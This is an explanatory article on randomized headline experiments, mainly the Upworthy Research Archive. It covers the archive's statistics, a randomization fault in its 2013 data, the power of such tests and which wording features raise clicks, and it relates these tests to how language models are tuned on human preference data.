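# What thousands of randomized headline experiments reveal about optimizing language against human reactions

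## What is a headline experiment, and what do the public archives record?

In a headline experiment, a publisher shows randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story and counts how many click on each. This is a form of A/B testing, which websites also use to compare prices, colors and photographs. Because readers are assigned at random, if one headline draws more clicks than luck can explain and nothing else about the preview differs, the wording caused the difference.

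News sites have run well over a million of these tests. In each one, somebody writes several headlines, measures how people react, and keeps the one with the best score. The results are of interest outside newsrooms because companies that build AI language models now do something similar when they train the models on human reactions. The headline tests are simpler, and part of the record is public.

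Each version in a test is called an *arm*. An *impression* is one reader's browser session assigned to one arm, whether or not the reader noticed the headline. The *click-through rate* is clicks divided by impressions.

The largest public collection comes from Upworthy, a US media site founded in 2012 that rose quickly on Facebook and faded almost as quickly. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) gives the results of every test the company ran between January 24, 2013 and April 30, 2015.

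### One test, from draft to publication

Upworthy did little reporting of its own in those years. Its writers looked for videos and other material online they thought deserved a bigger audience, then wrote new packaging for it. They had to write 25 headlines for each item. Shortly before the archive begins, Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, published the drafts for a video in which a congressman used photographs of celebrities to attack Arizona's immigration law. The drafts included "Can You Spot The Celebrity Immigrant?" and "Cool Senator Or The COOLEST Senator?", which wrongly called him a senator. In the final headline, the team asked what Selena Gomez and Justin Bieber were doing in the House of Representatives.

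Editors picked the few versions they thought most promising, and these became the arms of the experiment. Each arm was a "package" of a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. Two headlines and two images could make four arms, but editors rarely tested every combination. They also didn't include a plain headline as a control, so every arm was a version meant to win.

*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a set of slides by a Yale marketing professor, shows two headlines from one Upworthy test on a story about the death penalty. The first was "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". The second described the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, then added the teaser "But This?"

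When a reader's browser requested a page, Upworthy's software chose one arm at random and built it into the page. The package appeared in a sidebar beside the article the reader had come for, and Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) note in *When curiosity gaps backfire* that every arm of a test occupied the same position. The company ran only one experiment at a time across the site. Sometimes the package was at the bottom of the page, below the first screen, so some readers counted as impressions never saw it. The experiments therefore measured the effect of offering a headline, whether or not the reader saw it, which statisticians call an intent-to-treat design. Counting unseen headlines lowers every click-through rate, but it distorts the ratio between two arms less, since readers should have missed both about equally often.

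The "$3 Million" headline got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions, a rate of 0.63%. The "But This?" headline got 26 clicks from 2,974 impressions, or 0.87%. The relative difference between the two rates, called the *lift*, is 39% (Sudhir's slide has 38%, which is what the rounded rates give). The second headline got only seven more clicks, and the gap between the rates is about 1.1 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces with samples like these. If readers were equally likely to click either headline, a gap at least this wide would turn up in more than one test in four. Sudhir attributes the difference to framing, which may well be the cause, but these counts can't establish it.

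Other tests were less close. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives an example in which one headline got 120 clicks from 4,155 impressions and its rival got 41 from 4,080, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Upworthy's editors followed each test on a dashboard in a system they called the Farm. The dashboard showed each arm's impressions and clicks, along with a company-made figure labeled "significance". Nobody calculated beforehand how many readers a test would need. Editors watched the running numbers and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough, which introduces errors. If they disliked the result, they could rewrite the packages and start over, and the archive lists the second attempt as a separate test.

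Otherwise they chose a version to show every reader from then on. They usually chose the top scorer, though Matias and colleagues report that editors sometimes chose a different one. This fits the account that Upworthy's editorial director, Sara Critchfield, gave in Nieman Lab's *If you're not feeling it, don't write it* (2013). She described curators who were obsessed with metrics and had direct access to the analytics for their own work, but also said that Upworthy could not separate data from human editorial judgment.

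### What the archive contains

The full archive holds 32,487 tests with 150,817 arms, which together received 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks. Tests averaged between four and five arms. Ye and colleagues count an average of 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks per arm, a click-through rate of 1.52%. The middle half of arms had between roughly 2,700 and 4,100 impressions. The death-penalty pair therefore had a typical number of impressions but fewer clicks than usual.

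These totals mix tests of headlines with tests of images. Ye and colleagues removed the image tests, leaving 17,681 tests of 77,245 headlines, a more useful count for studying wording. They also found that impressions from all the tests made up 22.9% of Upworthy's total traffic. A companion file lists another 78,232 packages that never ran in a real experiment, including drafts that editors rejected.

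The archive's omissions limit the questions it can answer. It has no data on individual readers, so researchers can't tell whether one headline appealed to the young and another to the old, or whether the same person clicked again a week later. Matias and colleagues chose not to share individual-level data because they considered this much safer for privacy. The image files are also missing, but each image has an identification number, so researchers can compare arms that shared a picture. Time spent on the site appears only as a daily average for all visitors, which doesn't show whether the people who clicked "But This?" went on to read the article. The archive also has no figures for sales, advertising, shares, or clicks on the published version after the test ended.

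The column named "significance" is easy to misread, because in statistics the word refers to how easily chance could have produced a result. Matias and colleagues interviewed seven current and former employees to find out what the columns meant, and a former lead engineer explained this one. For each web page that hosted a test, the software compared an arm's click-through rate with the combined rate of all other packages that had ever appeared in a test on that page. It then merged thousands of these comparisons into one number per arm. The number therefore mostly compares an arm with headlines for other stories, shown at other times, and is of little use for judging whether the arm beat its rivals in the same test. Engineers also kept changing the formula. To find out whether the "But This?" headline really won, a researcher has to use the impressions and clicks, as above.

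The team divided the archive at random into three parts, balanced by week:

- an exploratory part, with 4,873 tests
- a confirmatory part, with 22,743 tests
- a hold-out part, with 4,871 tests

The Upworthy Research Archive is split into exploratory and confirmatory parts because anyone who searches 150,000 headlines for patterns will find some. If you test enough features (numbers, question marks, celebrity names), a few will correlate with more clicks by chance. The split lets a researcher search the exploratory part freely, write down a specific prediction, and then check it against tests that played no role in suggesting it. According to the archive's website, researchers could use the confirmatory part only after their analysis plan had passed peer review.

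### The fault in the randomization

All of this depends on readers having been assigned at random, and in 22% of the tests they probably weren't. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) identified 7,004 tests that may be affected, all run between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014.

Software that picks an arm at random for each session should give every arm nearly the same number of impressions. With about 6,000 sessions split between two arms, a gap of more than 150 or so should occur in only one test in twenty. An imbalance too large to be plausibly due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch. The team got its first clue when the researchers Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson alerted it to mismatches in the archive.

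Matias, who co-leads the project, described the investigation in a post on its website. Before publishing, the team had read the assignment code and run simulations, and the code was fine. But when they plotted the suspicious tests by date, they saw that the problem began abruptly in June 2013 and stopped in January 2014. Former Upworthy engineers remembered no code change that would explain this, but suggested that the cache might have been the cause. This was an outside service that stored copies of pages so that the site could handle bursts of visitors. If it was misconfigured, it would have fetched a page with one arm of a test, shown that arm to everyone until the copy expired, and then fetched a page with the next arm.

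If this theory is right, the imbalance between the arms should depend on when editors published an article relative to when the cache expired, and so should vary with the hour of day. It did vary by hour, which is good evidence for the theory but not proof, because the team has no record of the cache's settings.

When a cache shows the arms in turns, each arm can reach a different audience, because different people visit at different times. Upworthy's staff believed that when an article about a celebrity took off on social media, the celebrity's fans could make up most of a test's participants that day. If one arm ran while those fans were arriving and the other ran an hour later, the test would partly compare two groups of visitors. Matias and colleagues advise researchers to treat the affected tests as not randomized and exclude them from any study of cause and effect.

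Sudhir gives no date for the death-penalty test, so it may be one of them. Its two arms differ by only 43 impressions, a gap that could easily arise by chance. That is mildly reassuring, but a cache that switched arms often enough would also have produced nearly equal counts.

Matias reports contacting seven teams that had published causal studies using the archive (six peer-reviewed studies, according to the archive's website). The teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. One team had studied pronouns, length and other features in 24,333 pairs of headlines, and another had studied positive and negative words across 22,743 tests. Both got nearly identical results the second time.

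Matias reasons that a pattern that holds across more than 25,000 tests is statistically hard to overturn with a few thousand more. The averages are therefore unlikely to change much, but a person who draws a lesson from a single test from those months could still be misled.

Newer papers handle the problem in different ways. *TEA-Time* (2026), a study of how experimental effects carry over from one period to another, excludes the whole window. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024), published a month before the formal correction, uses tests from the entire period and mentions no exclusion.

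### Headline testing at other publishers

Upworthy was an early user of headline testing, and other publishers followed. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people in the US media business about the practice. Most tests compare two to five headlines, usually on the homepage, and often run until the software reports a statistically significant winner. Some systems then show the winner to all readers automatically, while others let the newsroom choose. At three of the news organizations, which had no testing system, staff changed the headline on a story that was doing badly and checked whether traffic rose. This is not an experiment, because traffic to a story also changes for other reasons.

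The New York Times began testing headlines on its homepage around the end of 2015, according to its editors in ProPublica's *When Machines Learn by Experimenting on Us*. Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines* reports that a dedicated two-person team started in April 2016. In a passage quoted in *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), the Times explained that half of readers see one headline and half see another for about half an hour, after which the more popular one stays.

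The results are harder for outsiders to see. A Times editor told ProPublica that "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived." had raised readership by 1,006 percent over "Life after a plague destroyed his world." That is an elevenfold difference, but it is an example the editor chose, and it comes without counts. For a while outsiders could see the competing headlines, because the testing software left them in the page's code. Princeton CITP's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* introduced a browser extension that displayed the alternatives when a reader hovered over a Times headline, but the Times kept the number of clicks on each one private.

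More is known about the Washington Post's tests because Shulman and colleagues obtained 8,972 of them, run from March 2021 to December 2022. The Post used software from Chartbeat, a company that sells audience analytics to publishers. Chartbeat steers new readers toward whichever headline is ahead so far, while Upworthy kept the arms equal in size, a difference that matters when comparing the two. Returning readers keep seeing the same version. A test ends when the software reaches 95% confidence in a winner. If that hasn't happened after 20 minutes, the headline with the highest click-through rate wins. The Post provided the data to the researchers under an agreement, with totals for each headline but nothing on individual readers.

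Chartbeat's own collection is by far the largest. For *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) worked with 1,023,996 tests from 1,314 web domains, run between April 2015 and April 2020. DeWilde worked at Chartbeat during the study. The team kept only 140,918 tests after removing headlines in other languages, abandoned tests and, most consequentially, every test without a statistically clear winner. The remaining tests are therefore a poor guide to the typical test, in which the headlines may hardly differ. The median site had run 19 tests, while a couple had run tens of thousands.

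Headline testing is still growing. Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* mentions websites that run more than 1,000 tests a week. In 2024 the company added a feature that uses generative AI to suggest headlines. Tests without AI headlines still outnumbered tests with them ten to one in the first half of 2025, according to Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*.

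Very little of this data is public. Most publishers release only anecdotes and marketing figures, though researchers who negotiate access occasionally publish a study. Matias thinks the Upworthy archive may still be the largest open collection of randomized trials in the social sciences, but it covers one unusual site over 27 months that ended in 2015. More archives may become public, as Matias pointed to a Minnesota law, due to take effect in 2025, that would require technology firms to release records of their tests.

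### How a language model learns from human reactions

Tuning a language model on human reactions starts with data much like these. A *preference pair* is two texts and a record of which one people preferred. The death-penalty headlines make one, with "But This?" as the preferred text, though a simple pair doesn't record that it won by seven clicks. In the classic method, developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which reads a text and returns a score, higher for the kind of text people preferred. The language model then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The score is only an estimate, and training on it without a limit could pull the model far from normal writing. So developers keep a copy of the model from before tuning, the *reference model*, and penalize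 the tuned model for drifting from it. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when both models give every possible text the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. A shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It still uses the reference model, and *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study that tunes models on headline tests, explains that a setting called beta limits how far the tuned model can move away from it.

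## How much does the choice of headline change the number of clicks?

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) compared about 53,700 Upworthy headlines from 12,448 tests. Click-through rates ranged from zero to 14.89%, with a median of 1.07%, and 99% of headlines stayed below 6%. Most of that spread has little to do with wording. A headline can get a high click-through rate because people want to read the story, because it is better than its rivals for the same story, or by chance.

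To separate these, we have to compare headlines within single tests. Robertson and colleagues print four examples, three of which had four headlines each. Click rates ranged from 0.58% to 0.94% for a marijuana story, from 0.41% to 0.65% for a story about superheroes, and from 0.66% to 1.10% for one about a child choosing between cartoons. In each of these tests, the top headline got about 1.6 or 1.7 times the rate of the bottom one. The fourth test had only two headlines, at 0.92% and 0.21%, a ratio of more than four. We need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce before crediting the writers with any of these differences.

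### How noisy is one click-through rate?

Take the archive's average arm, with its 54 clicks from 3,569 impressions (1.52%). If Upworthy had shown the same headline to another 3,569 readers from the same audience, it might have got 47 clicks, or 62. The *standard error* is the typical size of this wobble. For a click-through rate p measured on n impressions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the average arm, the standard error of the click rate is about 0.20 percentage points. If the true rate is 1.52%, about 95% of repeated measurements would fall between 1.1% and 1.9%.

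When clicks are rare, the standard error of a headline's click rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of clicks. With 54 clicks, the error is about 14% of the rate. Precision therefore depends more on clicks than on impressions, and halving this error takes four times as many clicks.

The difference between two headlines' click rates is noisier than either rate alone, because both rates vary by chance. Its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.29 percentage points, which is 19% of the average click rate. Two identical headlines would differ by more than this in about one test in three, so a measured lift of 20% from an average-sized test is weak evidence that one headline is better.

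The two death-penalty headlines in Sudhir's slides got only 19 and 26 clicks, so the 39% lift measured for "But This?" over its rival is even less certain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true lifts reasonably compatible with the counts, runs from about −23% to +151%.

By the same arithmetic, chance could explain most of the difference in three of the four examples above. If those tests had the average number of impressions, a headline with a click rate of 0.7% would have got about 25 clicks, with a standard error of a fifth of its rate. Among four identical headlines, the highest rate would then typically be about 1.5 times the lowest. The observed ratios are barely larger. The exception is the gap between 0.92% and 0.21%, which would be about four standard errors wide. Chance almost never produces a gap that large in a single comparison.

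### What size of difference can a test detect?

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that two identical headlines would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. This requires a measured gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The *power* of a test is the probability that it reaches this threshold when the headlines truly differ by a given amount. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

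A test has 80% power when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of repeated tests clear it. For two average Upworthy arms, the gap would have to be 0.81 percentage points, a lift of roughly 53%. The required lift is near 60% in a more exact calculation, which accounts for the extra noise that comes with the better headline's higher click rate. The table uses the more exact calculation, with the weaker headline at 1.52%.

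| True lift | Chance that two average arms show a significant difference | Impressions per arm needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 417,000 |
| 10% | 8% | 107,000 |
| 20% | 17% | 28,000 |
| 40% | 48% | 7,600 |
| 60% | 79% | 3,700 |

A headline with a true lift of 5% passes the significance threshold barely more often than an identical headline, which passes 5% of the time. Detecting that lift reliably would take about 400,000 impressions per arm, more than a hundred times the average. One four-headline test of that size would have used the traffic of about 100 ordinary tests. Upworthy published several stories a day and wanted quick answers, so it couldn't run tests that large, and its system missed nearly all small improvements while still detecting big ones.

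Publishers with higher click-through rates can learn faster. Chartbeat found that the number of impressions its tests needed to produce a winner was roughly inversely proportional to the winning headline's click-through rate. The shortcut predicts this, because a slot with twice the rate gets the same number of clicks from half as many readers. About half of Chartbeat's tests finished within 2,500 impressions, which would yield 38 clicks across all arms at Upworthy's average rate. Tests that end so soon must be running in slots with higher click-through rates, comparing very unequal headlines, or declaring winners on little evidence.

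### How much do headlines for the same story really differ?

Because a single test is so noisy, thousands of them give better evidence. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) set aside 4,305 Upworthy tests from October 2014 onward to check their predictions. In 2,892 of these tests (67%), at least one pair of headlines with the same image and lead paragraph had click-through rates that differed with a p-value below 0.05.

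The right comparison is higher than 5%, because the tests had an average of 4.28 headlines, and four headlines make six pairs, each with its own 5% chance of a false positive. If the six comparisons were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance just over a quarter of the time. The actual figure is about one in five, because the pairs overlap and a headline that gets unusually few clicks by chance can differ from all three others at once. With six headlines, it is more than one in three.

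Still, 67% is far above the 20% expected by chance. If every test with a true difference between headlines showed a significant pair, and one in five of the rest did so by chance, nearly three-fifths of the tests would need a true difference to reach 67%. The real share should be higher, since many true differences are too small to detect. However, Upworthy's editors could stop a test when the gap looked convincing, which would produce extra low p-values by luck and inflate this estimate.

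The 67% figure also allows a rough estimate of how much headlines differ in their true click rates. This estimate assumes that each test has four arms, one per headline, and that the true rates for one story follow a bell curve around their average. For 67% of tests to contain a significantly different pair, the standard deviation of the true rates has to be about 1.4 times the standard error of one arm. About two-thirds of the measured variance among headlines for the same story would then be real, and one-third noise. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2023) fitted the distribution of effects directly and estimated a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.4, but it used only arms with at least 100 clicks and let images vary along with headlines.

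Arms with more clicks have less noise, so similar ratios imply somewhat different true effects. Together, the two estimates suggest that a typical pair of headlines for one story has a true lift of perhaps 10% to 20%. This figure is rough, and the editors' habit of stopping tests early may have inflated it. A lift of that size matters to a business that depends on traffic, but a comparison of two average arms would usually fail to detect it.

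Most tests contained a significant difference, even though the typical difference is hard to detect, because the best and worst of four headlines are much further apart than two headlines picked at random. On the bell-curve assumption, only about a quarter of all pairs would reach significance, but two-thirds of tests would contain at least one such pair.

### The few very large effects

Coey and Hung found that extreme effects are more common than a bell curve predicts. A test that Ye and colleagues published as an example shows how large the differences can get. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions. Another headline for the same story described Yoko Ono as the only thing standing between New York and "Catastrophic Gas Fracking." It got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, a click rate 122% higher. A third, which told readers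 how they could help in under five minutes, got 19 clicks from 2,639 impressions, and its difference from the first could be due to chance.

In the test with 120 clicks against 41, from the same paper, the stronger headline's click rate was 187% higher, with a confidence interval from about two to about four times the weaker headline's rate. Jung and An give a pair of headlines about the mental health of superheroes. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, more than four times the 0.27% for a headline about why no one calls Batman crazy even though he has PTSD.

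None of these pairs was chosen at random, and neither was the New York Times's elevenfold example. Still, testing is useful for finding the occasional headline that doubles or triples the clicks, and even a crude test can detect an effect that large. If every headline were within a few percent of its rivals, an editor could pick one by taste and lose few clicks.

Poynter, a journalism institute, reported on an analysis of 10,000 Chartbeat tests from more than 100 publishers, which found that trying more than one alternative headline improved the odds of a big gain. This is plausible, since testing more headlines gives an editor more chances to find a better one. But noise would also produce this pattern, because the highest of six random results tends to be higher than the highest of two.

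### Why stories matter more than headlines

Click rates differ much more between stories than between headlines for the same story. Among the headlines that Jung and An used for training, the median click rate was 1.0% (weighted by impressions) and the 95th percentile was 3.1%, so one headline in twenty got at least three times as many clicks per impression as the median. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is about a factor of two. The mean and median in Robertson and colleagues' sample imply nearly the same spread.

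By comparison, the noise in an average arm is 14%, and the true differences among headlines for one story have a standard deviation of perhaps 10% to 20%. Because variances add, we can estimate each source's share of the total. On the ratio scale, the story and its circumstances account for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in click-through rates, and wording and luck account for the rest. This is a rough estimate, but the inputs would have to be badly wrong for the story and its circumstances not to be the largest source of variation.

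Robertson and colleagues found that clicks varied with a story's subject and, much more, with its publication date. Entertainment stories drew more clicks, and stories about government and the economy drew fewer. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for stories published one standard deviation later. The researchers suggest that readers may have grown tired of Upworthy's style. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in a headline's share of negative words raised the odds by 1.5%.

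Rates also drifted over shorter periods. *TEA-Time* grouped headlines with similar meanings into 50 clusters and tracked each cluster's click-through rate. The median change from one month to the next was 0.22 points, about 15% of the cluster's average. The headlines in a cluster belonged to different stories, so part of that change reflects which stories ran. The change is about as large as the typical true lift between two headlines in the same test.

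Comparing the raw rates of headlines from different tests is therefore a poor way to learn about wording. A model trained to predict those rates could do fairly well by recognizing popular subjects while learning almost nothing about how to write a headline. Jung and An guard against this in one of their methods by giving each story its own appeal term, so that recognizing the subject doesn't improve the model's score. An editor who judged headlines by raw rates would likewise undervalue the 0.92% headline in Robertson and colleagues' fourth example, which beat its rival by more than four to one though its rate was below the site's median.

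## Which kinds of wording win more clicks?

Upworthy tested whole headlines, not single words. To learn whether negative words draw clicks, for example, researchers check across thousands of tests whether the more negative headlines tended to get more clicks. They compare headlines only within a test, so a popular subject or a busy news day can't explain the result.

One of the two common ways to measure how wording affects clicks is to compare pairs of headlines. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) formed 24,333 pairs of headlines that shared a story, an image and a week. The headline with the higher click-through rate was the winner. For each feature, such as the presence of "I" or "my", they scored a pair 1 if only the winner had it, −1 if only the loser had it, and 0 otherwise. They then used a logistic regression on eleven of these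 scores to estimate how much each feature changed a headline's odds of winning when the other ten were equal. This method counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

Robertson and colleagues kept the click counts. They modeled the probability θ that a reader clicks on a given headline in test i as

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = α + αᵢ + β₁ × positive + β₂ × negative + controls

Here α is the average level, αᵢ adjusts it for how well the headlines in test i did overall, and "positive" and "negative" are the shares of positive and negative words in the headline. The controls are the headline's length, its complexity and the date. Because each test has its own αᵢ, the estimates of β₁ and β₂ come mostly from differences between headlines for the same story.

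### Why it is hard to credit a single word

Random assignment shows that one headline caused more clicks than another, but not which part of the headline was responsible. Lemaire, Yin and Netzer illustrate this in *Words That Matter* with two headlines. "OUTRAGE as New Policy Threatens Jobs and Families" has a click rate of 6%, and "New Policy Aims to Improve Job Security and Support Families" has 3%. The angry word "outrage" could explain the difference, but so could the first headline's shorter length or the two headlines' opposite claims about what the policy does.

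A cleaner experiment would add the word to randomly chosen headlines and leave the others unchanged. Upworthy's writers wanted the best headline, so they had no reason to do this and usually changed several things at once.

Gligorić and colleagues argue that their estimates can still be read as causal because their eleven features were almost unrelated to one another (no correlation was stronger than 0.13). This is a fair argument for those eleven features, but it doesn't address anything they left out. A writer who adds "I" to a headline usually also adds a narrator with an opinion, as in the winning superhero headline that ended "and I agree." The regression's estimate for "I" therefore includes whatever effect the narrator had.

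Lemaire and colleagues try to correct for other differences between headlines with and without a given feature. They do this by using a language model to turn each headline into a list of numbers that captures its content and style. Across 43 features, their estimates matched the raw difference in clicks when the two headlines differed by only one word. As more words changed, their estimates stayed about the same while the raw difference moved away from them. That is encouraging, although a stable estimate could still be wrong.

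Both methods also leave selection bias in place. Editors chose which headlines to test from about 25 drafts, so the archive includes only the ones they picked. If editors favored headlines with "I", they would have picked some weak ones, and "I" would look less effective than it is.

### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743 tests and removed those with only one headline, which left 12,448. They counted emotional words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a commercial dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. It lists 744 negative words and 620 positive ones. When a word such as "not" came shortly before a listed word, they reversed the listed word's category, so "not happy" counted as negative.

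In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so a 2.3% increase would take the average rate in the sample from 1.39% to 1.42%. An average arm in the archive has 54 clicks, so one more negative word would add about one click.

Letting the effects differ from story to story slightly raised the average effect of negative words and roughly doubled that of positive words. It also widened the 99% interval for the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words, from 1.3%–1.8% to 1.1%–2.5%. The wider interval is more believable, because the simpler model had no term for the other ways in which headlines for the same story differ.

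The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy. Headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks, and negative words raised clicks less when the headline also had moral words.

The same paper also has evidence that upsetting headlines don't always win more clicks. A second analysis used the NRC lexicon, which assigns words to emotions such as anger and joy. The researchers had predicted that anger, fear and sadness would raise clicks and that joy would lower them. A one-standard-deviation increase in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, and the same increase in joyful words lowered them by 0.9%. But fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and angry words had no clear effect.

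The choice of dictionary doesn't seem to explain the conflict, since the main result held when the researchers counted positive and negative words with the NRC lists instead. One analysis measured whether a headline was negative, and the other measured which emotion it expressed. The most common negative words in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which express disapproval but aren't necessarily frightening. Robertson and colleagues also point out that earlier work linking fear and anger to online success mostly studied sharing, which is public, unlike clicking.

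Word lists also measure emotion crudely. Eight people rated a sample of the headlines, and their average ratings correlated only weakly with the dictionary scores, from 0.22 for anger to 0.30 for sadness. LIWC counts "pretty" as positive even in "pretty awful". Gligorić and colleagues checked whether such errors mattered by dropping each of the most common emotional words in turn. The benefit of negative words barely changed, so no single word was responsible for it.

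### Pronouns, articles and length

The table converts the estimates by Gligorić and colleagues into win rates. Each row describes a pair in which only one headline has the feature and the other ten features are equal. If the feature made no difference, the headline with it would win 50% of the time.

| Feature | How often the headline with it wins | Clear effect (p below 0.01)? |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 56.0% | Yes |
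| "he", "she", "it" | 55.4% | Yes |
| Negative word | 54.5% | Yes |
| "a" or "an" | 53.1% | Yes |
| "they", "them", "their" | 52.3% | Yes |
| Longer than its rival | 51.8% | Yes |
| "you", "your" | 51.3% | No |
| "the" | 50.8% | No |
| Easier to read than its rival | 50.5% | No |
| Positive word | 49.0% | No |
| "we", "us", "our" | 46.3% | Yes |

A headline wins here if its measured click rate is higher. Luck affects that measurement, so the true advantages are somewhat larger than these percentages suggest. Given the spread of click rates estimated in the previous section, a 56% win rate corresponds to an average lift of roughly 4% or 5%. The 54.5% win rate for a negative word corresponds to a lift of 3% or 4%, not far from the 2.3% that Robertson and colleagues found by a different method.

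Both papers estimate that positive words lower clicks, but the effect is clear in only one. The other paper's method ignores the size of each win, which gives it less power to detect a small effect.

The result for "you" was weak, with a p-value of 0.044, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter one the team had set in advance. The common advice to address the reader directly may suit other kinds of writing better. Lemaire and colleagues estimate that "you" raises the chance of success in donation appeals and loan requests, though their data didn't come from experiments.

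The advantage of longer headlines may be specific to Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues also found it, and it was larger than their effect for negative words. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the odds of a click by about 4%. Shulman and colleagues found the same pattern at Upworthy but saw no link between length and clicks at the Washington Post.

### Simple wording and numerals

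Shulman and colleagues tested whether readers prefer simple headlines. They scored each headline on an index of common words, short words and sentences, informal style, and length in characters. After removing canceled tests, they had 7,371 tests from the Post and 22,664 from Upworthy. They compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test to see whether a larger gap in simplicity went with a larger gap in clicks.

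Simpler headlines got slightly more clicks. The correlation between simplicity and clicks was 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in clicks at the Post and 0.05% at Upworthy (the squares of the correlations). The other two papers are consistent with a very small benefit. Gligorić and colleagues found no clear effect of readability, and Robertson and colleagues found a slight advantage for less complex headlines in one of their two models.

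The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, gives two Post headlines as an example. The headline "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here's why they shouldn't say too much." scores as simpler than "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don't bet on it." The simpler one is a word longer. The second also contains slang and a question, so a difference in clicks between them would be weak evidence of the effect of simplicity alone.

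To get around this, Shulman and colleagues ran their own experiment, varying the complexity of the headlines themselves. They showed ten headlines to 524 people recruited online and asked which they would choose to read. When the target headlines were simple, 69% of participants picked one of them over the control headlines, compared with 44% when the same headlines were complex. This effect is far bigger than the one in the field data, probably because the researchers wrote versions that differed sharply in complexity and gave people a short list to choose from. Nearly all of Upworthy's readers, who didn't have to choose anything, ignored the headline.

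The researchers repeated the experiment with professional writers, many of them current or former journalists, and found no preference for simple headlines. They also showed this group six pairs of Post headlines and asked which had won. The writers got about three right, as they would have by guessing.

Numerals have a somewhat larger effect. In *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, Peters and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same two sets of tests and found that, after adjusting for other features, headlines with at least one numeral drew 5.2% more clicks at Upworthy and 3.6% more at the Post. The Upworthy increase would be about three extra clicks for an average arm.

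Headlines with numerals can also differ in other ways, such as promising a list or making a more precise claim. So Peters and colleagues also ran an experiment with 765 people that varied only how a headline expressed a quantity. People chose headlines with "3" more often than those with "three" or "several". Precision can't be the reason, since "three" is as precise as "3". Putting the words in an eye-catching font didn't close the gap, so the digit doesn't seem to win just by standing out. The evidence for numerals is stronger than for most of the findings above because it combines tests at two publishers with an experiment on the feature itself.

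### Questions and other advice that fails

Many people expect question headlines to do well, because a question seems a natural way to make a reader curious. At Upworthy they tended to lose to other headlines for the same story. (Language models share the mistaken expectation.)

Questions do work in some settings. INFORMS's *Q&A-Style Messaging Can Increase Public Health Engagement and Information Seeking, Study Finds* describes Facebook ads about COVID-19 that either posed a question and answered it or gave the same facts directly. The question ads brought 9% to 11% more visitors per dollar to a government health site. This result may differ from Upworthy's because the health ads competed with plain statements, while Upworthy's questions competed with other headlines designed to make readers curious, often by withholding a key fact.

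In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) tested which headline features changed clicks at Upworthy, using features that earlier research or industry advice had identified as important. Together the features did affect clicks, but the advice was not always right about whether a particular feature, such as a question, would help or hurt.

Theories about wording often allow for opposite effects, in which case an editor can't use them to choose between headlines. In a 2021 draft, Banerjee and Urminsky review research suggesting that uncertain wording can attract readers by making them curious, or put them off by sounding less credible. Easy sentences are more pleasant to read, but difficult ones can make people engage more deeply.

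### What held up in new data

The archive's team released its data in stages, which allowed a fair test of these patterns. Gligorić and colleagues published their predictions in 2021, when they had only the exploratory part, which gave them 5,048 pairs. Four features had shown a clear effect there: negative words, length, first-person singular pronouns such as "I", and the pronouns "he", "she" or "it". All four effects held up in the confirmatory data. The effects of "a" or "an" and of "they", and the penalty for "we", became clear only in the larger sample.

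The remaining four predictions failed. The team had expected positive words, "the" and easy reading to lower a headline's chances, and "you" to raise them. None of these had shown a clear effect in the exploratory data, and some of the predictions rested mainly on studies of tweets, songs and novels. Patterns found in one set of Upworthy's own tests, by contrast, reappeared in another set.

Robertson and colleagues also fixed their predictions in advance. They were right about positive and negative words, but of the four emotions, only sadness and joy had the predicted effect.

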